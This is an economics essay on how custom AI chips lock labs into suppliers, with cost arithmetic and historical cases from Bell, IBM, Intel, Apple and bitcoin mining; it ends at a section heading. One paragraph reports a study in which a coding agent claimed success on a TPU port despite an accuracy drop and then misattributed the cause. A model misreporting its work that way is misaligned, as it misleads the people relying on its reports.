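*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. An owner installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500. The first publisher can then insist on paying little more than $3,500, and the owner will do better to accept than to lose the customer, so $2,000 a day is at risk.

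The press owner can also hold up the publisher. The publisher loses a lot of money if it misses a day's printing, so the owner could claim that the press keeps breaking down and ask for higher payments. A contract helps, but the publisher cannot wait for a court to enforce it.

A custom chip can bind a lab to its supplier even if many suppliers competed for the contract. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes how the winner of an open competition gains an advantage over the losers because it controls assets that suit only that deal. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". The number of suppliers that bid for a lab's business is therefore a poor guide to how many options the lab will have two years later.

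A lab with a custom chip makes at least four investments of this sort. The most obvious is the chip design. Klein and colleagues use the example of dies, the heavy moulds that stamp car body panels. A chip built around one lab's models may be of little use to other labs, just as a die for a Ford is of little use to other carmakers.

The lab also writes low-level software that works only on that chip and builds data centres whose racks, cooling and network suit it. Its researchers shape the models to the hardware, for example by choosing a model size that fits the chip's memory and splitting the work to match the network. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, describes the fixed network that links Google's TPUs as very efficient for large training jobs that fit its layout but awkward for models that do not.

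The supplier takes a risk too. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Amazon's Trainium2 was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". The better Trainium suits Anthropic, the less it may suit Amazon's other customers, and the harder Anthropic can bargain over the price. Mutual dependence can deter each company from exploiting the other, but only while both have about as much to lose.

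### What a supplier can charge a locked-in lab

Suppose a lab pays its chip supplier $10 billion a year. The next-best supplier would charge $10.5 billion for the same computing power, and moving the lab's software would cost $1.5 billion. Spread over three years, the move costs $0.5 billion a year, so leaving would cost the lab

$10.5 billion + $1.5 billion / 3 = $11 billion a year

The current supplier can raise its price to almost $11 billion before the lab gains by leaving. If the lab already keeps its software running on both chips, it can leave at once, and the limit falls to $10.5 billion.

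Half of the possible $1 billion increase comes from the current chip being better value, and the other half from the cost of moving. Keeping the software running on a second chip removes only the half that comes from moving. It could still save the lab up to $500 million a year, enough to pay 500 engineers $1 million each. The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Situation | Highest annual price before the lab gains by leaving |
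|---|---|
| Software runs on one chip, and the lab recovers the cost of moving over three years | $11 billion |
| Software already runs on both chips | $10.5 billion |
| Software runs on one chip, and the lab must recover the cost of moving in one year | $12 billion |
| Coding agents cut the cost of moving to $0.3 billion, recovered over three years | $10.6 billion |

All four figures assume that the next-best supplier has chips to sell, which it may not in a shortage.

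The supplier may choose to charge less than the limit. Klein and colleagues argue that companies often keep their promises because they want future business. This incentive is enough as long as the future business is worth more than the one-off gain from breaking a promise. It is weaker if the supplier thinks the lab will soon leave or fail.

A lab that expects its supplier to charge more later can also ask for a discount before it commits. A supplier that expects to collect an extra $1 billion a year for three years could offer a discount of up to $3 billion to win the lab, ignoring interest. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, and in the simplest models the discount fully makes up for the higher price later. A chip supplier's investment in a lab might partly be a discount of this kind. However, *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) concludes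 that switching costs raise suppliers' profits overall in most models, though it reports little convincing evidence from real markets. A discount also compensates the lab only with money, and the lab still depends on one supplier afterwards.

The threat of leaving a supplier may be worth a lot to a lab even if it never leaves. SemiAnalysis estimates that competition from TPUs saved OpenAI about 30% on the cost of its computing fleet before the lab had used any TPUs. Outsiders cannot easily check this figure because the prices are private. OpenAI also had other reasons to expect good terms, including its size.

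*Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008) shows that the same logic applies when a company makes part of its own supply. This can raise the company's profit even if its own version costs more to make, because the outside supplier then lowers its price. For a lab that buys $10 billion of merchant chips a year, a 5% discount would save $500 million, so a custom chip programme that loses $300 million a year would be worth keeping if it won that discount. A lab's chip programme has therefore not necessarily failed if the lab still buys mostly from Nvidia.

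### What it costs to keep software running on two chips

Most AI developers write their programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which hides many of the differences between chips. The framework relies on kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on a particular chip. Nvidia's kernels use CUDA, its own programming platform, while TPU kernels use a language called Pallas. *CLiS* (2026), a paper on faster video generation on TPUs, explains that GPU instructions have no direct TPU equivalent. Even a well-translated kernel can lose its speed, because a GPU can skip unneeded work with little overhead, while a TPU may do the work anyway and discard the result.

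Some programming languages work on several kinds of chip. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that engineers used one of them, Triton, to move 16 kernels from GPUs to Meta's own accelerator, MTIA. Eleven worked well enough without a rewrite, and the other five needed changes, some of them minor. Triton saved a lot of work, but the engineers thought the most complex kernels might need a separate version for each chip.

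AI coding agents have made the first draft of this work very cheap. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) had Claude Code move ten research projects from Nvidia GPUs to TPUs. The agent used between $2 and $23 of tokens per project and usually took about two hours. Eight of the projects worked as before after the move. On average, a person had to step in 2.4 times per project.

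Checking the work was harder. Of the 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those gave no error message. One program ran normally on a single TPU chip, but its accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89% when the agent spread it over four, and the agent still reported success. The probable cause was an old software library that limited the size of each chip's training update before averaging the updates, while the GPU had applied the limit once to the whole update. When the researchers asked about the drop, the agent blamed the TPU's number format, which could not be right because the single chip used the same format.

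These were small projects that could run on one chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. A frontier lab trains across many thousands of chips, where a mistake like this is harder to find and much more expensive.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write kernels for different chips. One specialised agent got 87% of the test operations right on an Nvidia chip and 25% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Specialised agents used about 5 million tokens for each operation that worked, which is only about $7 at the study's average cost. The models tested were weaker than today's, so the gap has probably narrowed, but kernels may still be easier for agents to write for Nvidia chips because Nvidia's software is more mature.

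Costs continue after the software works. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a 2026 field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that engineering cost more than the hardware. Some faults appeared only after the system had started normally and begun receiving real requests. The team eventually got both of its models working.

In a 2025 account of several faults, Anthropic explained that it runs Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. Each needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic aims to give users equally good answers on all of them. One fault was a hidden bug in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. InfoQ (2025) reported that the bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Supporting all three kinds of chip takes extra work, but it lets Anthropic move computing jobs between suppliers.

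Suppliers can also pay to make switching easier. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's software for running PyTorch programs directly on TPUs. Sun and colleagues used the software to move one more experiment, which needed only 28 lines of new executable code. Training was 1.86 times as fast as on an Nvidia L4, a modest GPU, and cost 25% less. Older TPU software was slower because it left the chip idle most of the time. Programs that need special kernels still need TPU versions of those kernels, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

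Small labs gain less from their freedom to switch chips. They often run models with free software such as vLLM and SGLang. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that the developers of these programs prepare new models for Nvidia chips first, with passable support for AMD. A large lab can write its own code for another chip, but a small one may have to wait for the developers. With TorchTPU, TPUs could also be among the first chips supported.

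### How many chips a custom design needs

A lab that designs its own chip can work out its break-even point in the same way as a company that sells chips, with the saving on each chip in place of the profit:

break-even number of chips = design cost / saving per chip

If designing a custom chip costs $500 million and each chip saves the lab $10,000 compared with a merchant chip, the lab breaks even at 50,000 chips. If the design costs $100 million, it breaks even at 10,000. A lab that needs 20,000 chips would lose $300 million on the more expensive design and gain $100 million on the cheaper one.

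This assumes that the chip works and that the lab still wants it when it arrives. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* warns that custom chips take a long time to design, which is risky when models change quickly. If one design in four were useless, the break-even number for the $500 million chip would rise from 50,000 to about 67,000. The merchant supplier could also cut its price. A cut of $4,000 per chip would reduce the saving to $6,000, and the lab would need about 83,000 chips to break even. The lab must also pay for new software, and for another design when the chip goes out of date.

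A small lab therefore has to buy merchant chips or rent someone else's custom chips, while a large one can design its own or get a discount by threatening to. This cost gap makes it harder for the small lab to grow. Cheaper design, perhaps with the help of AI, would make custom chips worthwhile for more labs. It would help less with the shortage of advanced manufacturing, because a lab with a small order would still need a foundry to accept it.

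New labs have no old software to move, so they can choose whichever chip is the best value. Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs can make it easy for a new supplier to enter a market on a small scale by serving new customers, but hard to enter on a large scale. Small-scale entry suits accelerator designers poorly because they need large orders to cover their costs, and the labs that place large orders are the most expensive to move.

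### Why a supplier may want a competitor

A supplier can lose a sale because the buyer expects it to raise the price later. Suppose a lab could save $1 billion a year for three years by moving to a new chip, and moving costs $1.5 billion. The lab would gain $1.5 billion. But if it expects the supplier to raise the price by $1 billion a year after the move, it expects to lose the $1.5 billion moving cost and does not move. The supplier could promise to keep the price low, but the lab may not believe it.

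A supplier can make its promise not to raise the price later believable by licensing another company to make the same chip, because competition will then hold the price down. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) shows that a monopolist can earn more this way when its customers face large set-up costs, even though it gives up some later sales. If those costs are small, it can usually earn as much without a competitor.

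Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, makes a similar argument about quality. A contract can set a price, but it is hard to write down everything that makes a product good, which for an accelerator might include quick bug fixes and help from the supplier's engineers. If the supplier licenses a second producer, the two have to compete on quality, so buyers expect better service and order more. The extra demand can outweigh the higher cost of having two producers. Chipmakers often licensed second sources in the early decades of the industry.

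An advanced accelerator is harder to second-source because both suppliers would probably depend on TSMC's capacity. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* points to another drawback of second-sourcing. The prospect of later competition lowers the first supplier's expected profit, so it may build less capacity for the buyer, which is a serious problem when chips are scarce.

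Software can also partly protect a lab from its supplier. A lab that uses TorchTPU can keep most of its program in ordinary PyTorch and move it back to Nvidia chips if Google raises its prices. Google may win more customers by making it easier to leave. But it still controls the supply of TPUs, so TorchTPU protects a lab less than a second company selling the same chip would.

### When owning the chip solves the problem

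Klein and colleagues expected companies to merge when their investments were too specific to one partner for a contract to protect. Their main example is General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In 1919 GM agreed to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. Demand then grew much faster than either company had expected. GM thought the price had become too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, but the Fisher brothers still ran it. The dispute ended only when GM bought the rest in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase later disputed this account, arguing that Fisher had not exploited GM. The contract still shows how hard it is to set a fair price years in advance.

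Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why a merger should help, since a self-interested supplier becomes a self-interested employee. They answered that the owner decides whatever the contract leaves out. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Ownership therefore affects each side's bargaining position when they renegotiate, and so how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

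Suppose that adapting a lab's models to a supplier's chip would cost the lab $300 million and save $500 million. The work is too complicated to describe in a contract, so the two companies would bargain over the saving afterward. If they split it equally, the lab would get $250 million, less than it spent. It therefore doesn't do the work, although the two companies together would have gained $200 million. If the lab owned the chip business, it would keep the whole saving and do the work. But the chip engineers would have a weaker claim on the results of their own ideas and might put less effort into them.

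Who should own a chip's design depends on whose work matters more and who cares about decisions over the chip. Grossman and Hart show that separate ownership works well when each company's results depend mainly on its own decisions, which roughly describes the sale of standard GPUs. When one company hardly cares about the decisions, the other should control both sides. That favours a lab owning the design of a chip for its own models, since a design partner such as Broadcom probably cares little about how much memory the chip has as long as it gets paid. Trainium is a harder case, because Amazon wants a chip it can rent to many customers and Anthropic wants one that suits Claude. Either owner would sometimes make choices that discourage the other from investing.

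A lab that owns its chip's design still depends on its other suppliers. The design partner knows the chip's layout in detail, so replacing that partner partway through development would repeat work and delay the chip. Google reduces this risk by using both Broadcom and MediaTek, but few labs order enough chips to support two partners.

The foundry is even harder to replace, because engineers design the chip's layout to one foundry's rules and would have to redo much of it for another. TSMC doesn't depend on the lab in the same way. Klein and colleagues noted that book publishers rarely own presses, since almost any press can print a book and no press depends on one publisher. TSMC's factories likewise serve many customers, so it can replace a lost order with someone else's. It also has good reason not to overcharge one customer, because it wants to keep the others' trust. But if a lab suddenly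 needs more chips than its contract covers, TSMC decides whether to make them.

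## Historical cases from computers and phones

Chipmakers and their largest customers formed ties long before AI labs existed. Five cases from American computing and telephony show what happened to companies without such ties. The oldest involves AT&T, the telephone monopoly whose Bell Labs invented the transistor.

### Bell's patents

In the early 1950s, AT&T's Bell System provided nearly all American telephone service. AT&T also owned Bell Laboratories, which did research, and Western Electric, which made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment because Bell's telephone companies bought all their equipment from it.

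The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, accusing AT&T of shutting out other manufacturers with exclusive contracts and by refusing to license patents. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T's research, lobbied for the company, and in January 1956 the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked, and later patents at reasonable royalties. About 58% of the existing patents were mainly useful outside telephony, in industries where AT&T sold nothing.

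In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues used this split to test whether free patents help newcomers, and whether they still help when the patents' owner also controls the customers. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed from Bell's. The team matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949.

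Other companies cited the two groups about equally often from 1949 to 1954. From 1955 to 1960, each Bell patent received an average of 0.020 more citations a year than the comparison group predicted. Without the decree it would have received about 0.115, so the increase was

0.020 / 0.115 ≈ 17%

The rise began a year before the decree, probably because Bell had offered the licences in 1954. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from everyone else rose by 6%. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already had licences from Bell, and they did not cite its patents more than before, so a general boom in electronics is unlikely to explain the result.

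The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern, since another version of the research put the rise in citations at 7%. But the published paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), again finds gains only outside telecommunications. The free patents had almost no effect in telephone equipment. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Other manufacturers had gained the right to make equipment they could hardly sell, which is a clear example of customer foreclosure.

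The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies, which could then buy equipment from anyone. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% (likely range 7% to 31%) compared with similar fields where Bell had not been active. Bell patented about a quarter less, but it produced as many of its most important patents as before. Cheaper electronics may have attracted some of the new manufacturers anyway. Still, the contrast with 1956 suggests that newcomers needed customers more than patents.

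Companies needed know-how as well as patents. Bell had started licensing its transistor patents in 1952, before the decree, apparently in part to placate the government. Each licensee paid $25,000 in advance, and Bell held a nine-day course on how to make transistors. More than 30 companies bought licences, and early users included Texas Instruments and a struggling young Japanese company that became Sony. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that inventions building on the transistor jumped after this licensing, but that a later cut in royalties brought no further increase. Companies that attended the course gained most relative to their earlier patenting, although companies that had not attended produced most of the new inventions.

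The Bell case differs from AI in two important ways. First, Bell's telephone companies had no competitors and could afford to buy from an expensive in-house supplier, whereas an AI lab that uses a poor chip may lose customers to other labs. Second, Bell's licensees could build a small factory and start production, whereas a patent licence would not give a new accelerator designer high-bandwidth memory, a place in TSMC's schedule or software as mature as Nvidia's. But if every hyperscaler filled its data centres with its own chips, a newcomer would be in much the same position as an independent maker of telephone equipment in 1956.

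### IBM and its imitators

IBM made chips for its own computers and, for decades, did not sell them to other companies. It built its System/360 mainframes (large central computers), launched in 1964, from small modules of its own design. *Examining a technology sample kit* (Shirriff, 2021) reports that by 1966 IBM was making more than 100 million modules a year at about 40 cents each. IBM also invented the type of memory chip that most computers use today, and in 1970 it began selling a mainframe whose main memory was made of IBM chips.

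Owning the chip business did not always get IBM the best chips. Competitors moved to integrated circuits, which put a whole circuit on one piece of silicon, while IBM kept using its modules. Shirriff thinks this was a sensible choice in 1964, because integrated circuits were not ready, but that IBM stayed with the modules for too long.

Other companies could not buy IBM's chips, but they could make equipment that plugged into its computers. Disk drives, tape drives, printers and memory made up 50% to 75% of the price of a computer system, and IBM charged enough for them that competitors could undercut it. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (10th Cir. 1975), the number of companies making such equipment for IBM machines grew from two or three in 1966 to about 100 in 1973. One of them, Telex, sold almost exact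 copies of IBM's devices.

IBM responded partly by changing how its machines connected. Its disk drives had needed a separate control unit, and customers paid $2,875 a month for the unit and three drives. In 1970 IBM built the controller into one of its processors and offered three compatible drives for $1,550 a month. Competitors' drives could not connect to the built-in controller at the time. IBM's new price was lower than theirs, but it still expected a profit of more than 20%.

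In 1971 IBM also began to offer long leases. A customer who signed for two years got a 16% discount and had to pay five months' rent to leave in the first year. An IBM marketing director estimated that the leases halved the rate at which competitors won orders. But competitors had offered similar leases for years, and Telex kept adding customers.

IBM's pricing of memory resembles a problem AI companies could face. Rivals could make memory for IBM computers but could not easily make the processor. In 1972 IBM set the rent for memory on its new machines at $5,200 a month per megabyte, which was less than it thought a newcomer would have to charge. At the same time, it set the rent for one new processor at $30,700, up from $20,600 for the previous model. A customer's total bill might hardly change, but more of it now went toward the processor. IBM defended these prices by saying that the new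 processor was much better and the new memory much cheaper to make.

Telex sued IBM, and in 1973 a trial judge decided that IBM had acted illegally and awarded Telex $259.5 million. An appeals court reversed him in 1975, holding that he had defined the market wrongly and that IBM's price cuts and leases were ordinary competition. The definition mattered because IBM had started with the whole market for devices that worked with its computers, while its share of the entire computer industry's revenue had fallen from 64% in 1952 to 35% in 1970. Telex ended up owing IBM $18.5 million for stealing trade secrets.

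Some rivals went further and built whole computers that ran IBM's software. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the System/360, left IBM in 1970 and started one such company, according to the Computer History Museum's *Copycats & Competitors*. The Australian Computer Society's history project describes his machines as consistently better value than IBM's. These companies still depended on IBM, because their products could stop connecting to IBM's whenever IBM changed its designs. In 1984 IBM settled a European competition case by promising to publish the technical details that others needed, generally within four months of announcing a product, the Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 when IBM extended the agreement.

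IBM's in-house chips did not keep competitors out, because customers could combine equipment from different companies. Buyers of today's AI systems have less freedom to do this. Nvidia designs its processors, networking equipment and software to work together, and a company that makes only networking equipment depends on Nvidia to let it connect. The bigger difference is that IBM's customers were banks, airlines and government offices. IBM could overcharge them but had no reason to put them out of business, whereas a chip supplier with its own AI lab competes with some of its customers.

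### A second source for the PC

IBM had its own chip business, but it chose an Intel processor for the personal computer (PC) it launched in 1981 because it wanted the PC on sale quickly and Intel's chip was ready. IBM did not want to depend on one small supplier, so it insisted on a second source, and AMD took that role. In 1982, Intel and AMD signed a technology exchange agreement, which Intel was eager for at the time, that let each make products designed by the other. They were to exchange designs of equal value, using a system that gave each part points for its complexity, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

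IBM also bought about 12% of Intel for $250 million at the end of 1982, which helped Intel pay for new factories. This is an early example of investment between a chip designer and its main customer, though here the customer was the investor. IBM sold the last of its shares in 1987.

The agreement with AMD broke down over the 80386 processor, launched in 1985, which Intel decided to make alone. By then so much software ran only on Intel's x86 family of processors that PC makers had little choice but to adopt the next generation. IBM no longer controlled the market, and Compaq brought out a PC with the new chip in 1986, months before IBM did, although the chip had no second source. This fits the theory that a second source is worth most to a supplier before its customers have committed.

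AMD began arbitration against Intel in 1987. In 1990 the arbitrator found that Intel had broken the agreement, but also that AMD had not kept its side. He later gave AMD the right to use the disputed Intel technology in its own version of the 80386. An appeals court cancelled that part of the award in 1993, and the Supreme Court of California restored it in 1994. AMD had already begun selling its version in 1991, more than five years after Intel launched the 80386 and about two years after Intel launched the 80486.

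The 1982 contract largely failed to protect customers when they needed it, but it had a more lasting effect on market entry. Early access to Intel's designs gave AMD factories, engineers and customers for x86 processors. AMD later designed its own, and in 2003 it introduced a 64-bit version of x86, which Intel then adopted. AMD is now also Nvidia's main rival in merchant accelerators. No one planned that when the contract was signed, and an agreement with a weaker company might have produced no rival.

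AMD had advantages that a second source for accelerators would lack. It had its own factories, and its chip ran programs written for Intel processors without changes, so a PC maker could switch suppliers from one model to the next. Unlike Compaq, however, each of the largest AI labs buys enough chips to demand special terms, as IBM did.

### Intel's payments to computer makers

AMD survived as a competitor, but in the 2000s it accused Intel of paying computer makers not to buy AMD processors. The main method was a discount that depended on what share of its processors a computer maker bought from Intel. Such a discount can exclude a rival even when Intel's price stays above its costs, because no computer maker could stop buying from Intel altogether. Consumers wanted Intel machines, and AMD could not make enough processors to replace Intel's.

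Suppose a computer maker needs 100 processors. It has to buy at least 70 from Intel, whose list price is $100, and could buy the other 30 from either company. Intel offers a 10% discount on every processor if the maker buys all 100 from it:

100 from Intel: 100 × $90 = $9,000  
70 from Intel and 30 from AMD: 70 × $100 + 30 × AMD's price

The second option costs less than $9,000 only if AMD charges under $66.67. AMD therefore has to offer a discount of more than 33% to beat Intel's 10%. The fewer processors AMD can compete for, the larger the discount it needs. If it could compete for only 10, it would have to give them away. Economists use such calculations to assess whether a competitor with Intel's costs could have matched the offer.

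The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009. It found that Intel had given discounts of this sort and had also paid HP, Acer and Lenovo directly to delay, limit or cancel computers with AMD processors, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market*. Lawyers call these payments "naked restrictions" because their only purpose is to keep out a rival.

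The case against the discounts eventually failed in court. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2014, but in 2017 the higher Court of Justice sent the case back because the General Court had not examined Intel's argument that an equally efficient rival could have matched the discounts. In 2022 the General Court found the Commission's calculations on this point inadequate and annulled the findings on the discounts and the whole fine. The Court of Justice confirmed that judgment in 2024. The courts found only that the Commission had not proved the discounts were harmful, without finding that they were harmless.

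The case against the direct payments survived. The Commission fined Intel €376 million for them in 2023, and Intel appealed. The General Court upheld the decision but cut the fine to €237 million (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Microprocessors market*, 2025). The ruling came 18 years after the conduct ended, and the reduced fine was less than a quarter of the original.

The American cases ended sooner, in settlements. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in November 2009 and agreed not to reward customers for avoiding AMD. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued the following month. Under the FTC's 2010 settlement, Intel could no longer make discounts depend on buying only or mostly from Intel. It also had to keep a standard connection for other companies' graphics chips working for at least six years. This protected Nvidia, whose graphics chips still needed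 an Intel or AMD processor beside them. New York State settled its own case in 2012 for $6.5 million. Intel did not admit breaking the law in any of these settlements, so they are weaker evidence than a court judgment.

Dell used only Intel processors until 2006. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that payments from Intel had reached 76% of Dell's operating income in one quarter. When Dell announced that it would also use AMD processors, Intel cut the payments. The cut equalled about three-quarters of the fall in Dell's operating income in the next quarter. Dell paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting the allegations. On the SEC's account, Dell could easily have used AMD processors from an engineering standpoint, but it had come to rely on Intel's money.

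A chip supplier that invests in or lends to an AI lab could gain similar influence over it, even if the contract allows the lab to buy elsewhere. But Intel had enough factories to supply nearly everyone and was competing with a rival that needed customers. In an accelerator shortage, designers can sell all they make, so a supplier gains little from paying a lab to avoid rivals. It could instead deliver earlier to loyal customers.

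### Apple and the foundries

Apple depended on outside processors for most of its history. Its Macintosh computers used chips from Motorola, then from IBM and Motorola, and starting in 2006, from Intel. In 2008 it paid about $278 million for P.A. Semi, a company of about 150 people that designed low-power processors. Apple wanted the engineers more than the existing product, so P.A. Semi's customers, including defence contractors, had to look for a new supplier.

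Apple gained independence in stages. Its A4 chip, first used in the 2010 iPad, had a processor core (the part that carries out instructions) designed by Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs. From 2012 Apple designed its own cores but continued to use Arm's instruction set, the list of commands that software can give a processor. Between 2020 and 2023 it replaced Intel's processors in its computers. The process took 15 years from its purchase of P.A. Semi, and Apple paid for it with profits from one of the best-selling products in the world. Apple still needs a licence from Arm. Many other chip designers do too, which helps explain why they objected when Nvidia tried to buy Arm.

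Some of Apple's suppliers lost heavily. Imagination Technologies, another British company, had designed the iPhone's graphics processors and earned about half its revenue from Apple. In 2017 Apple told the company it would stop using its designs within two years, and Imagination's shares fell more than 60% in a day. A chip designer can depend on one very large customer, just as people worry that AI labs depend on chip designers.

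Apple brought chip design in-house but came to rely on a single outside manufacturer. Samsung made the early iPhone processors while also selling phones that competed with the iPhone. Apple moved to TSMC for its 2014 processor, then used both foundries for the 2015 one. That meant laying out the same chip twice, and customers compared the two versions' battery life. From 2016 TSMC made all of Apple's new iPhone processors, and later its computer processors too. Apple had been able to choose between Intel and AMD processors for its computers, but now it depended on one foundry, though TSMC, unlike Samsung, did not sell phones.

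TSMC's business model made it possible for a phone company to become a leading chip designer. Before Taiwan's government and the Dutch company Philips helped to found TSMC in 1987, a company without a factory usually had to rent spare capacity from a larger chipmaker, which might be a competitor and would serve its own products first. TSMC made only other companies' chips, so it had no products of its own to favour, and it could spread the cost of a factory over many customers. A newcomer still needed engineers and design software, but it no longer needed billions of dollars for a plant.

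Many companies took advantage of the separation of chip design from manufacturing. Nvidia, founded in 1993, has never owned a chip factory. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and later used TSMC to make processors that competed strongly with Intel's while Intel had trouble with its factories. Google's first TPU and every other custom AI accelerator also depended on this separation.

Separating chip design from manufacturing made it easier to enter design but harder to enter manufacturing, which became more concentrated. Around 2000, more than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips of the day. By 2020, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. The others could not afford each new generation of factory, and they could pay foundries to make their chips instead.

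Designing its own chips is harder for an AI lab than for Apple. Apple spreads the cost of a processor design over more than 200 million iPhones a year, while a lab may need only hundreds of thousands of accelerators. An iPhone processor also needs little outside the phone to be useful, but accelerators are useful only in large groups that need special networking and a lot of high-bandwidth memory. However, an accelerator costs thousands of dollars, so a lab can save far more on each one.

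### What the cases have in common

| Case | The tie | Effect on entry | Who depended on whom | Main difference from AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents, 1956 | One owner for telephone service, equipment and research | More inventions from small firms outside telephony, almost no change within it | Equipment makers needed Bell's telephone companies as customers | Bell's telephone companies had no competitors |
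| IBM and compatible equipment | IBM made chips for its own computers | About 100 firms made compatible devices by 1973 | The entrants needed to connect to IBM's machines | IBM did not compete with its customers |
| Intel and AMD, 1982 | A contract to share chip designs | AMD became a lasting rival | PC makers relied on Intel alone for the 80386 until 1991 | AMD had factories and could run the same software |
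| Intel's payments | Discounts and payments for avoiding AMD | AMD lost some sales, but nobody knows how many | Dell relied on Intel's money | Intel had chips to spare |
| Apple's processors | Apple designed its own chips | One strong new designer, which sells no chips to others | Apple relied less on Intel and more on TSMC | Apple spreads the design cost over far more chips |

In four of the five cases, the outsiders struggled less with the chip itself than with reaching Bell's telephone companies, connecting to IBM's computers, obtaining the next Intel design or persuading computer makers to give up Intel's money. Apple had its own customers, so it only had to find a manufacturer. These cases are a reason to judge a new accelerator by who is free to buy it as well as by how fast it is.

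These five cases are a poor guide to how often such ties do harm, because they are all famous, and a tie usually becomes famous through a lawsuit or a great success. Telex and AMD were large enough to sue, but a designer that never started because it expected every customer to already have a supplier left no court record. Legal history therefore probably omits the cases in which customer foreclosure worked best. It also omits the many long contracts that caused no trouble.

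Careful statistics reduce this problem only within a case. The Bell studies compare similar patents, but AT&T attracted attention because it was so dominant. Watzinger and Schnitzer also studied the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil and found a 15% rise in oil-related patents. This makes it less likely that the Bell result was a fluke, but it is only weak evidence about breaking up an ordinary company, because the government had singled out both companies as among the worst cases.

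Successful in-house chips are better known than failed ones. Several other phone makers tried to design their own processors, as Apple did. LG put its own processor in one phone in 2014 and then gave up. Xiaomi released a main phone processor in 2017 but did not release another until 2025. Oppo closed its chip division, which had about 3,000 employees, in 2023 before finishing a main processor. Huawei succeeded at design but lost access to TSMC in 2020 because of American export rules.

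## The case of Bitcoin mining chips

Few chip designers have competed with their own customers. Bitmain, a Beijing company founded in 2013, designs bitcoin mining chips, sells most of them, and uses some to mine bitcoin itself. It is the closest precedent for an accelerator supplier with its own AI lab.

### How mining works

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central operator. Thousands of computers keep copies of the payment record, and about every ten minutes a miner adds a new batch of payments, called a block. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares mining to a lottery. Miners run the block's data through a formula called SHA-256, changing one number each time, until one of them gets a result below a target. The winner currently earns 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. The network resets the target about every two weeks to keep the ten-minute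 pace, so adding machines does not produce more bitcoins.

Early miners used ordinary computers. They switched to GPUs in 2010, and in 2013 the first machines with application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) reached customers. A mining ASIC calculates only SHA-256. It lacks the circuitry that makes a GPU flexible, so it makes far more attempts with the same electricity. Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so GPU owners soon could not compete.

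Because the total reward is fixed, a miner's expected income depends on its share of the network's computing power, or hashrate. Each machine that a maker runs for itself therefore takes a little income from its customers. Refusing to sell is still a poor strategy for a maker with a small share of the hashrate. If a customer goes without a machine, the reward it would have won goes to all the other miners in proportion to their hashrate. A maker with 4% of the hashrate gains only about 4% of that reward, so d in the withholding condition is 0.04.

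Using a machine first and selling it later is more tempting. Suppose a new machine earns $20 a day after electricity costs, and its selling price falls by $8 a day as more machines join the network. A maker that runs it for 60 days earns $1,200 and loses $480 on the price, so it gains $720 by delaying the sale.

### Bitmain's position in 2018

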